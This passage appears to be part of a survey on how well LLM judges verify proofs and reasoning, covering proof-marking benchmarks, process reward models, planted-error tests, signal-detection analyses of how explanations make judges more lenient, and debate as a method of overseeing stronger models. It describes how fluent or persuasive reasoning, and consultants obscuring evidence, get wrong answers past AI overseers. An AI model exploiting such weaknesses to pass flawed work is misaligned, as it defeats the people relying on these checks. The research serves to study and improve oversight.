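*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reject an invalid proof for a wrong or incomplete reason, using 888 proofs that models had written for university and doctoral-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. Another model then compared each judge's reasons with the experts' analysis, and its comparisons matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% if its reasons also had to match the experts'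 analysis. So about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason.

Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer of the invalid proofs than GPT-5.5 did (37.9%), but nearly always for the right reason (35.0% of the invalid proofs). It also accepted 96% of the valid proofs, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. Its rejections were therefore more reliable than GPT-5.5's, but its approvals were much less so. Both judges would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues mainly kept proofs on which a smaller model had given conflicting verdicts.

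Researchers have begun to score judges' reasons outside mathematics too. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges look for answers that cite a document that a newer one has replaced. A judge gets credit only for naming the document and saying it has been replaced, not for criticizing its content.

### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024), in which experts marked the first wrong step of each solution, consists mostly of questions with a short final answer. A judge that has the correct answer can often detect a wrong solution without following its steps. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for a proof or other open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent more than 500 hours labelling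 the 1,860 steps, including three rounds of review. They also marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so in the example above they would have failed step 5 as well as step 4.

Weak judges approved almost every solution. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench* but only 2.5 on the new test. Each score is the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions that the judge accepts and the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error, so the score is near zero if either share is. The 2.5 and another figure that Pandit and colleagues report imply that Llama accepted about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

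Strong judges were much better at detecting that a solution was flawed than at locating the error. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with GPT-4o proofs in which experts had marked the first error. The table gives results for the OpenAI model in each study. For the sets from Pandit and Kong and their colleagues, the score is the average of the accuracy on sound work and the accuracy on flawed work, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50%. For the other two sets, the score is the percentage correct.

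| Reasoning to be judged | Judge | Right verdict | Right verdict and right error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 competition solutions (Pandit and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 89.7% | 76.7% (first wrong step) |
| 350 olympiad-style proofs (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% (first wrong step) |
| 200 university-level proofs (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 75.0% (first wrong step) |
| 888 advanced proofs (Kong and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 67.0% (matching reasons) |

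The proofs differ in difficulty, so the rows don't show progress over time. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so the best current judges may do better.

When a test asks for the first error in a proof, a judge that skips a trivial slip fails, even if it identifies the later error that invalidates the proof. For this reason, Kong and colleagues had their experts read whole proofs.

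### How judges miss errors in proofs

A judge can miss a gap in a proof by filling it in. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, read the explanations that judges gave when they accepted flawed olympiad proofs. Some judges repeated the faulty reasoning and endorsed it. Others supplied a missing justification and then approved the proof as if it had included that justification. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives a small example from formal logic. A solution concludes that something is controlled because it is operational and is a dispenser, but does not cite the rule needed to link the three properties. A formal checker rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it.

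Filling gaps in a proof is often reasonable, since all proofs outside formal languages leave something to the reader. But it is a problem when the judge is more capable than the author, because the judge may be assessing the proof it would have written instead of the one it was given.

Stricter instructions reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts on six models. A prompt demanding strict step-by-step checking brought false acceptances close to zero for most of the models, but it also made them reject many sound proofs. GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over sound and flawed proofs, fell by 27.3 percentage points. A high catch rate is therefore little evidence of a reliable judge without the judge's false rejection rate or its reasons.

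With all three prompts, the smaller models accepted more flawed proofs than the leading models did. Accuracy, averaged over sound and flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap judges match leading models on pass-or-fail marking at 1% to 10% of the cost. However, under pass-or-fail marking, a judge gets full credit for a correct verdict even if its reasons are wrong.

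Lenient judging also distorts comparisons between models. In *GTBench*, the test on graph theory, an LLM judge passed 82% of GPT-5's proofs and human experts passed 81%. But the judge passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs, more than twice the 12% that the experts passed.

Research mathematics is harder to judge because arguments are longer and depend on results the judge may not know. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses 21 proofs that experts had already assessed. A plain LLM judge found the errors in eight of the ten invalid proofs, but it missed false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in proofs that were otherwise well organised and rigorous in style.

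Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced a correction. The papers contained 109 known errors. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, missed about 40% of these errors after eight readings of each paper. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some may have been real errors the authors had not announced.

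In a further test, Barkallah and colleagues used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found and correctly described 54% of these errors in one reading, and 76% of its objections matched something the referees had found. These figures are rough because there were only 24 errors, but they suggest that when such a judge finds no errors in a research proof, that is weak evidence that the proof is correct.

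### Judges trained to score each step

The judges described so far are general language models following a written instruction. Developers can also train a specialised model, called a process reward model, to give every step of a solution a numerical score. It usually gives no explanation to check, and its users choose the score below which a step counts as wrong. Such models are convenient when a developer needs millions of scores, for instance to train another model.

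The score's meaning depends on the labels used in training. People can label steps as right or wrong, but this is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a model continue the solution from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the known answer. Pandit and colleagues object that the resulting scores measure whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct. Step 4 of the worked example could get a high score if most continuations ruled out −2 and gave 3 as the answer. The method also requires a known final answer, which most proofs do not have.

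Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model from Alibaba, scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on the test by Pandit and colleagues, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. The 37.3 is still well above chance. The solutions have about nine steps each, so a judge that reported no error half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would score only about 10. Pandit and colleagues describe the 37.3 as worse than random guessing, but they put guessing at 50, which is too high. Even so, much of the process reward model's skill did not carry over to harder, open-ended problems.

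Training can also produce a judge that gives reasons. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model with about 2,000 expert analyses of proofs and rewarded it for matching the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On new proofs, its verdicts were substantially more accurate than GPT-5.5's.

A prompted judge can also work through a solution one step at a time. Do and colleagues recommend showing the judge only the question and the preceding steps, and they tested this on competition problems. GPT-4o's accuracy in labelling steps as correct or incorrect rose from 82% when it saw the whole solution to 92% when it saw only the earlier steps. Its accuracy on relevance and coherence barely changed. A measure that gives correct and incorrect steps equal weight rose only from 0.80 to 0.82, so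 most of the improvement probably came from fewer false alarms about correct steps.

### Accuracy by type of error

A single accuracy figure can hide a type of error that a judge regularly misses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested for this with questions on medicine, law, science, logic, mathematics and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each correct answer, using one of four types of error, with 523 pairs per type. A factual fabrication is a plausible claim with no basis. A logical reversal might turn a necessary condition into a sufficient one. An overclaim removes words such as "usually", and an omission leaves out an essential limit, such as the patients for whom a drug is unsafe.

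Seven judges released in 2024 and 2025 had to choose the better answer in each pair, and they saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven. Guessing would give 50%.

| Planted error | All pairs | Pairs that at least one judge got wrong | Pairs made harder by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | 67–97% | 13–92% | 27–81% |
| Logical reversal | 88–99% | 53–87% | not reported |
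| Overclaim | 94–99% | 49–96% | not reported |
| Omission | 86–95% | 56–71% | 33–57% |

Li and colleagues chose the 245 pairs in the middle column because judges had failed on them, which partly explains the low scores there. The last column avoids this problem because Gemini 2.5 Pro altered its 139 pairs without reference to the judges' mistakes. In each pair, it added a small flaw to the good answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one.

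Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall but the worst at omissions on the full set (86%), while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge overall, was among the best at them (95%). GPT-4o-mini may have chosen the complete answers just because they were longer, since deleting a condition tends to shorten an answer. The three judges most easily misled when Li and colleagues padded the flawed answer to twice its length (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) all did well on omissions.

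On the harder omissions, where the flawed answer had gained extra statements, GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored 52% and 57%, close to chance. The other five scored between 33% and 38%, so they usually preferred the flawed answer. Some of those preferences may have been reasonable, because the changes had weakened the good answer and improved the flawed one. These results also come from only 30 pairs.

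Li and colleagues then checked whether the judges' stated reasons named the planted error. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the explanations for 100 correct verdicts from each judge, and it labeled 622 of the 700 as naming the error. A person reviewed the other 78 and disagreed with Sonnet 4.6 on ten. So about one in ten correct verdicts came with a reason that missed the error, although the reviewer could see Sonnet 4.6's labels and may have been influenced by them. On pairs that at least one judge got wrong, the share of adequate reasons ranged from 44% to 92% across judges, but these figures are based on very few verdicts per judge.

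The results also depended on which model planted the errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers for 200 of the same questions, the judges' accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points on average, and by up to 40 for factual fabrications. GPT-4o had rated the two sets of errors about equally subtle. The ranking of the judges stayed much the same except on omissions. A test with planted errors can therefore help a developer choose between judges, but it does not reliably predict how many errors the chosen judge will miss in use.

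### Errors that do not affect the answer

Many errors in a reasoning chain have no effect on its conclusion, so catching more errors is not always an improvement. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,260 chains that five models wrote while answering questions in mathematics, science and debate. Language models divided each chain into steps and recorded which earlier steps each one drew on. For the mathematics and science questions, Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether each inference was correct.

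In the chains of the three models trained for extended reasoning, 79.6% of the wrong steps did not connect to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. Many of the unconnected errors were in approaches that the model had abandoned. The models also checked their work about 19 times per chain. When a check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%.

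Scoring reasoning by its final answer would miss about three in ten of the errors that fed into an answer, because those answers were correct. It would also miss most of the errors unconnected to the answer, but that matters less if the overseer only wants to know whether the answer has good support.

Counting errors has the opposite fault, because a chain with ten mistakes in abandoned attempts and one sound derivation would score worse than a short chain whose only mistake produced its answer. If the model in the worked example had followed step 4 with "but −2 fails, so the only solution is 3", the chain would still contain a false step, but its conclusion would be well supported. A judge should therefore work back from the answer and check the steps that the answer depends on. An overseer looking for signs of bad intent would still want to read the abandoned attempts.

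The exact percentages may be inaccurate because an LLM judge decided which steps were wrong, and LLM judges miss errors. The automatic links between steps matched human annotation only moderately well (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and one missing link can make an error look unconnected to an answer that depended on it. The links also describe the text, not the computation behind it. Lee and colleagues measured how much hiding one step changed the model's prediction of a later one, and this measure predicted the links no better than assuming that each step depends on the nearest ones.

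Errors are probably more likely to matter in finished proofs, like those in the proof-marking tests, because authors usually leave out their failed attempts.

### Formal proof

In mathematics, software can check every step of a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs in formal notation. A program called the kernel then checks whether each proof establishes its theorem under fixed logical rules. Style and confident wording do not affect the result, and the kernel cannot fill in missing steps.

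On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, and describe it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than five years to read at ten seconds a line without a break, but the kernel can check it without anyone following the argument.

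People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every number at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, except −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function has no zeros with real part greater than 1, so a statement that covered only that region would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. Checking the statement means reading it and the definitions it relies on, which is far less work than reading the proof. The check is also easier for a famous conjecture, because many experts already agree on what it means.

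For less famous claims, a language model often writes the formal statement, so a judge is needed again. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check answers to mathematical questions. An LLM judge decides whether the formal statement matches the question, because Lean cannot. A small translation error can turn a false claim into a true one. Step 4 of the worked example falsely claims that 3 and −2 both solve the equation. If a translator reversed this to say that every solution is either 3 or −2, the statement would be true and Lean would certify it.

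Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such mistranslations. Their system breaks a proof into small claims, translates some of them into Lean, and uses the results to find the first wrong step. With GPT-5.4, the system was right on 81.4% of the olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone. When they relaxed the check that each translation was faithful, accuracy fell to 70.9%, slightly below the model alone.

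A formal proof of a conclusion also does not show that the original argument for it was good. Wang and colleagues point out that if an author argues from a to b and then from b to c, Lean may prove c from a in a different way, even though the author's step from a to b is wrong. The theorem is then true, but a judge of the author's reasoning should still flag the error.

Barkallah and colleagues note that formal libraries lack many of the definitions that current mathematical research needs. AI systems can now write formal proofs in huge numbers, so this obstacle may shrink. A greater obstacle for most other reasoning is that its premises are not mathematical. Lean could confirm that adding mass lowers the frequency in a particular equation for a vibrating violin bridge, but it would take experiments and judgement about the evidence to establish whether that equation describes a real violin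 with a mute on it.

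## Experiments that change the explanation and keep the answer fixed

When a judge approves a flawed proof, the writing may have misled it, or the judge may not know enough mathematics to find the flaw. Experimenters can measure the effect of the writing by having a judge assess the same answer twice, once without an explanation and once with one. Since only the explanation changes, any difference between the verdicts beyond the judge's random variation comes from the explanation.

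A judge may be right to change its verdict, because an explanation can contain a calculation that the judge can check or a slip that reveals a wrong answer. But the mere existence of an explanation is no evidence for the answer, since the model would have written one whether the answer was right or wrong. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers and count changed verdicts separately for right and wrong answers. A judge that gets useful information from explanations should become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it accepts more of both, it may only have become more lenient.

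### Factual answers with and without the reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten judges on short answers by the small model Qwen3-8B. On one set of 500 factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers, it accepted 57.8% without seeing the reasoning chains and 88.0% when it saw them. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 50% to 86%.

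Claude Sonnet 4.5 became a stricter judge, passing 18.8% of answers instead of 43.0%, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. In one case where reasoning helped the judges, Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but mentioned in its reasoning that some sources might give 1957, the correct year. The stronger judges rejected the answer after reading this.

The improvement in accuracy is smaller than it looks, because a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%. Claude also failed to pass 44% of the right answers when it saw the reasoning, compared with 9% when it did not. The instructions may be partly responsible, because judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. A chain that switches between several answers is a fair reason to be less sure, even if it ends on the right one.

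Accuracy was misleading in the other direction on a set of easy mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, but only because it accepted 99% of the answers. The number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12 to 26 out of 30.

The stronger judges resisted Qwen3-8B's reasoning but not that of a more capable model. Tu and colleagues repeated the factual test with answers and reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose answers were right 46.4% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shown the reasoning, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12% to 63%, and the share of right answers it rejected rose from 8% to 22%. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 55.8%.

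Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they did not measure this. The result matters for oversight because the supervised model may be at least as capable as its judge. A developer who had tested Claude only on the small model's reasoning would have concluded that it was safe to show Claude the reasoning. The judges in these tests had to answer without reasoning of their own, so a judge that could check the chain first might do better.

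### Separating fluency from factual content

Tu and colleagues tested which features of a reasoning chain influence judges by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's chains, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. They left the answers unchanged, and 44.8% were correct.

True statements at the start of the chain reduced Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. At the end of the chain, they had much less effect on these two judges (86.0% and 39.2%). Making one of the opening statements false lowered the rates slightly further, to 58.8% and 13.4%. With more false statements, GPT-4o's pass rate varied between 7.8% and 23.4% without a steady trend.

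Tu and colleagues conclude that judges respond to both fluency and factual accuracy. The evidence for fluency is less direct than this suggests, since each inserted sentence was fluent and the insertions disrupted the relevance of the chain. The test of factual accuracy is also limited, because it shows how judges react to false remarks about the solar system in an answer about something else, but not whether they notice a false premise that the answer depends on.

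Some judges rejected correct answers because of irrelevant remarks in the chain. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 24.4% of the correct answers with the original chains but only 1.0% with the true but irrelevant statements at the start. A judge of the reasoning should mark such a chain down for irrelevance, but these judges were asked only about the answer.

### Ordinary explanations of answers about images

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with more kinds of explanation. The 14 judges were models that accept images as well as text. Each saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The 180 questions in the main set concerned medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there.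 GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, and 96 were wrong and 84 right.

The same model also wrote the explanations, most of them 80 to 100 words long. Some were plain justifications written after the answer, some were the reasoning chains that accompanied it, and some were written to persuade. The table gives the average results for the 14 judges.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
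|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning chain | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain justifications made judges reject wrong answers less often, by 12.7 percentage points, about the same as the drop from persuasive arguments (12.5 points). Cai and colleagues also had three language models rate how much persuasive rhetoric the arguments contained. The ratings did not correlate with how much the arguments misled the judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that persuasive wording also raised the scores that LLM judges gave to wrong mathematical solutions.

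With reasoning chains, the average judge caught about 27 of the 96 wrong answers instead of 41, but accepted 74 of the 84 right ones instead of 64. These changes mostly offset each other, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that the judges caught about a third fewer wrong answers.

Explanations also changed confident verdicts. When shown an explanation, a judge accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Even on 70 easier questions, which the judges themselves answered with 93.2% accuracy, persuasive arguments reduced their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

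The effect also appeared when Gemini 3 Flash, rather than GPT-5.4 mini, wrote the plain justifications. Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.4 points. Six of the judges also rated responses that combined the explanation and answer, as in ordinary use. In this format, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 when the two were separate.

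### Signal detection: a lower bar or poorer discrimination?

A judge may accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at telling them from right ones, or because it has become more likely to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these two effects separately.

Suppose a judge forms an impression of how wrong each answer seems. Wrong answers usually seem more wrong than right ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge rejects every answer that seems more wrong than some threshold. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes where the threshold is. Cai and colleagues calculate them as

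d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge that rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0. When c is 0, the judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate as it rejects right ones. A lower c means that it accepts answers more readily.

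The study's averages without an explanation are 42.4% and 23.3%, which give

d′ = −0.192 − (−0.729) ≈ 0.54

c = ½ (−0.192 − 0.729) ≈ −0.46

With a reasoning chain, the averages are 28.6% and 11.7%, which give

d′ = −0.565 − (−1.190) ≈ 0.63

c = ½ (−0.565 − 1.190) ≈ −0.88

Discriminability therefore hardly changed, while the criterion moved a long way towards acceptance. The pattern was similar when Cai and colleagues did the calculation for each judge and averaged the results. The criterion fell by 0.45, and d′ rose by 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.31), so the data are compatible with a modest improvement in discriminability or with none.

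These judges were also poor at the task to begin with. Even with the best possible threshold, a judge with a d′ of 0.54 could correctly classify only about 61% of answers when half were right and half were wrong. The judges already accepted answers too readily, and the explanations made them accept even more readily.

The distinction affects what a developer should do. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that two models can discriminate equally well but have very different criteria, and so need different corrections. A stricter threshold can reverse the change if only the criterion has moved, but no threshold can restore discriminability once it has fallen.

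Applying the same formulas to Tu and colleagues' factual questions shows both kinds of change. A reply of "uncertain" counts as a rejection here.

| Judge and author of the reasoning | Reasoning shown? | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B judging Qwen3-8B | No | 50.3% | 15.5% | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| | Yes | 14.3% | 4.3% | 0.65 | −1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging Qwen3-8B | No | 71.4% | 9.5% | 1.88 | −0.37 |
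| | Yes | 92.4% | 44.0% | 1.59 | +0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 88.4% | 8.2% | 2.59 | −0.10 |
| | Yes | 36.9% | 22.4% | 0.42 | −0.55 |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning mainly shifted the judges' criterion, towards acceptance for the small judge and towards rejection for Claude. The falls in d′ are small enough to be chance, but the reasoning did not appear to help either judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude's accuracy rose because it became stricter on a set where most answers were wrong.

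DeepSeek's reasoning impaired Claude's judgment far more, lowering its d′ from 2.59 to 0.42. Claude could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. Cai and colleagues found a lower threshold and unchanged discriminability on average, but this pattern does not hold for every judge and every author.

The direction of the shift also varies. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that longer traces of a model's work should make an overseer more likely to reject an answer, because each additional step is something else to verify and the overseer may treat missing evidence as a sign of error. Claude's response to Qwen3-8B's reasoning fits this prediction, but most of the image judges shifted towards acceptance. A developer would have to measure the shift for the specific judge and the model it supervises.

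### What the text has to contain

Cai and colleagues used two controls to check whether the judges were responding to the content of the explanations. The first was a vacuous text that described a careful examination of the image in general terms but supported no particular answer. It raised the average criterion by 0.08, a slight shift towards rejection. The second was a reasoning chain taken from a different question in the same field. It made all 14 judges stricter and raised the average criterion by 0.95.

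An explanation therefore raised the judges' acceptance only when it supported the answer they were judging. Mismatched chains also increased the rejection of correct answers from 23.3% to 54.0%. Here the judges gave the text too much weight, because the instructions asked whether the answer was correct for the image, and that does not depend on the explanation.

The judges also used the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 of the judges, discriminability fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. But a supporting explanation still made the judges more willing to accept an answer that the image contradicted.

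Two judges did not become more lenient. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain justification. Its criterion rose by about the same small amount whether the text supported the answer or was vacuous, so the supporting content seems to have made no difference. Extra reasoning may have helped, because Cai and colleagues ran each judge at its lowest available reasoning setting, and Gemini's still allowed more reasoning than the others had. However, six judges they tested separately also reasoned first, and explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by about 8 to 14 points out of 100.

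The other exception was GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected 28.1% of wrong answers without an explanation and 38.5% with a plain justification. Its d′ rose by 0.50, but also by 0.29 with the vacuous text, so much of the gain may be unrelated to the explanations' content. On a second set of questions, about objects in images, plain justifications reduced Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%. The open-weight judges were much more susceptible in the main experiment, losing about 20 points on average.

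### Warning the judge

Cai and colleagues tried to protect ten of the judges from persuasive arguments by adding one sentence to their instructions. Without the added sentence, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when shown no explanation and 24.4% when shown one. Telling them to be conservative about accepting an answer raised the second figure to 30.4%, the best result of the five instructions tested. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive changed it by less than one point, and asking them to summarize the explanation did not help.

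Even the best average depends mainly on two small Google models, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, which each rejected wrong answers over 20 points more often. For the other eight judges, the instruction to be conservative added only about two points on average. The two Gemma models also rejected right answers about 15 points more often.

A change of criterion would produce this pattern. Calculated from the ten judges' averages, d′ is 0.51 without an explanation, 0.52 with a persuasive argument, and 0.55 with the argument and the instruction to be conservative. The instruction made some judges stricter, but there is little sign that it helped them find the faults in the arguments.

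### Should a judge be open to persuasion?

Someone could object that the image judges were right to take the explanations into account, since a judge that no argument could move would be of little use in a court or in a debate between models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes a related tension in the role of a legal judge, who must be open to what each party says but must not simply side with the better advocate.

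Researchers can test the objection when the right answer is known. A judge that responds to good arguments should be persuaded more by explanations of right answers than of wrong ones. In Cai and colleagues' study, plain justifications reduced the rejection of right answers by 10.7 points and of wrong answers by 12.7 points. Some of the explanations for wrong answers may have been good arguments apart from a false premise about the image, but the judges had the image and their task was to check that premise.

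Suttle and Lillis studied legal cases with no agreed right answer. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one of the court's judges had dissented. Four language models wrote arguments for both parties. Another model, acting as judge, then read the facts and one argument for each side, always written by different models, and decided who should win. The experiment covered 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

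Each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the advocacy should let each advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the departure from this:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates, and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one wins 75 of 100 cases, p₂ is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. It ranges from 0 to 0.5, the value when one advocate wins every case.

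Every judge was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time, so with the most persuadable judge, a party could lose nine times out of ten mainly because the other side had a better advocate.

Low persuadability was not always a good sign. The least persuadable set-up was GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, but it changed 58% of its verdicts when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties. It also changed its conclusion 82% of the time when it read only an argument against the one it had reached on its own. It had probably favoured neither advocate because it could not tell which argument was stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 11% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, and changed its conclusion in 7% to 11% of trials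 with a one-sided argument, which suggests that it had formed a view of the case.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found a similar problem with treating stability as good in itself. They edited texts to change either the substance of a claim or only its style. Their seven judges scored 0.945 for remaining steady when the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the substance changed. The judges generally noticed when a claim had become broader, but largely missed when it was asserted more strongly.

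Suttle and Lillis also looked for signs that their judges responded to legal substance. They had an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%, although only the highest was statistically significant on its own. Legal content therefore seems to have had some influence, but the study does not show how much of the advocates' success came from content rather than presentation.

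Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs (kappa 0.12). Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the LLM judges did. But the LLM judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it last. The LLM judges weighed something in the arguments differently from the graduates, but because there were no agreed right answers, the experiment cannot show whether this led to better decisions.

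## Experiments in which judges decide between arguing models

The judges that assessed answers about images read only one side of the case, and nobody pointed out its faults. In debate, a second model argues against the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Like other plans for supervising stronger models, the proposal assumes that judging an argument for the truth is easier than finding the truth. The opponent is supposed to make judging easier still by pointing to the faulty step. The proposal also assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, because a false account has to stay consistent under attack. If this second assumption is wrong, the judge will reward the better debater.

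True claims may not be much more persuasive than false ones when no opponent argues back. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were initially unsure, language models persuaded them of true and false claims about equally well. False claims did relatively worse only with people already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped the models less than it helped human persuaders.

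### Debate and consultancy, step by step

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used rules that several later studies adapted. Each question has one right and one wrong answer, and a debate about it goes as follows:

1. Each of two debaters, usually copies of the same model, receives the question and an answer to defend.
2. Both write an opening argument at the same time, without seeing the other's.
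3. In each of two further rounds, both read everything written so far and write another argument.
4. The judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

In consultancy, a single model defends one answer for three rounds, and the judge can ask it questions between rounds. Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats.

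The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. This makes consultancy easy for other procedures to beat. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses the answer it considers right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of human judges' errors in consultancy arise because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. An opponent in a debate could bring that evidence up.

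### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the original proposal, the debaters break a large question into smaller ones until they disagree about something the judge can check directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first model traces through the function, the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

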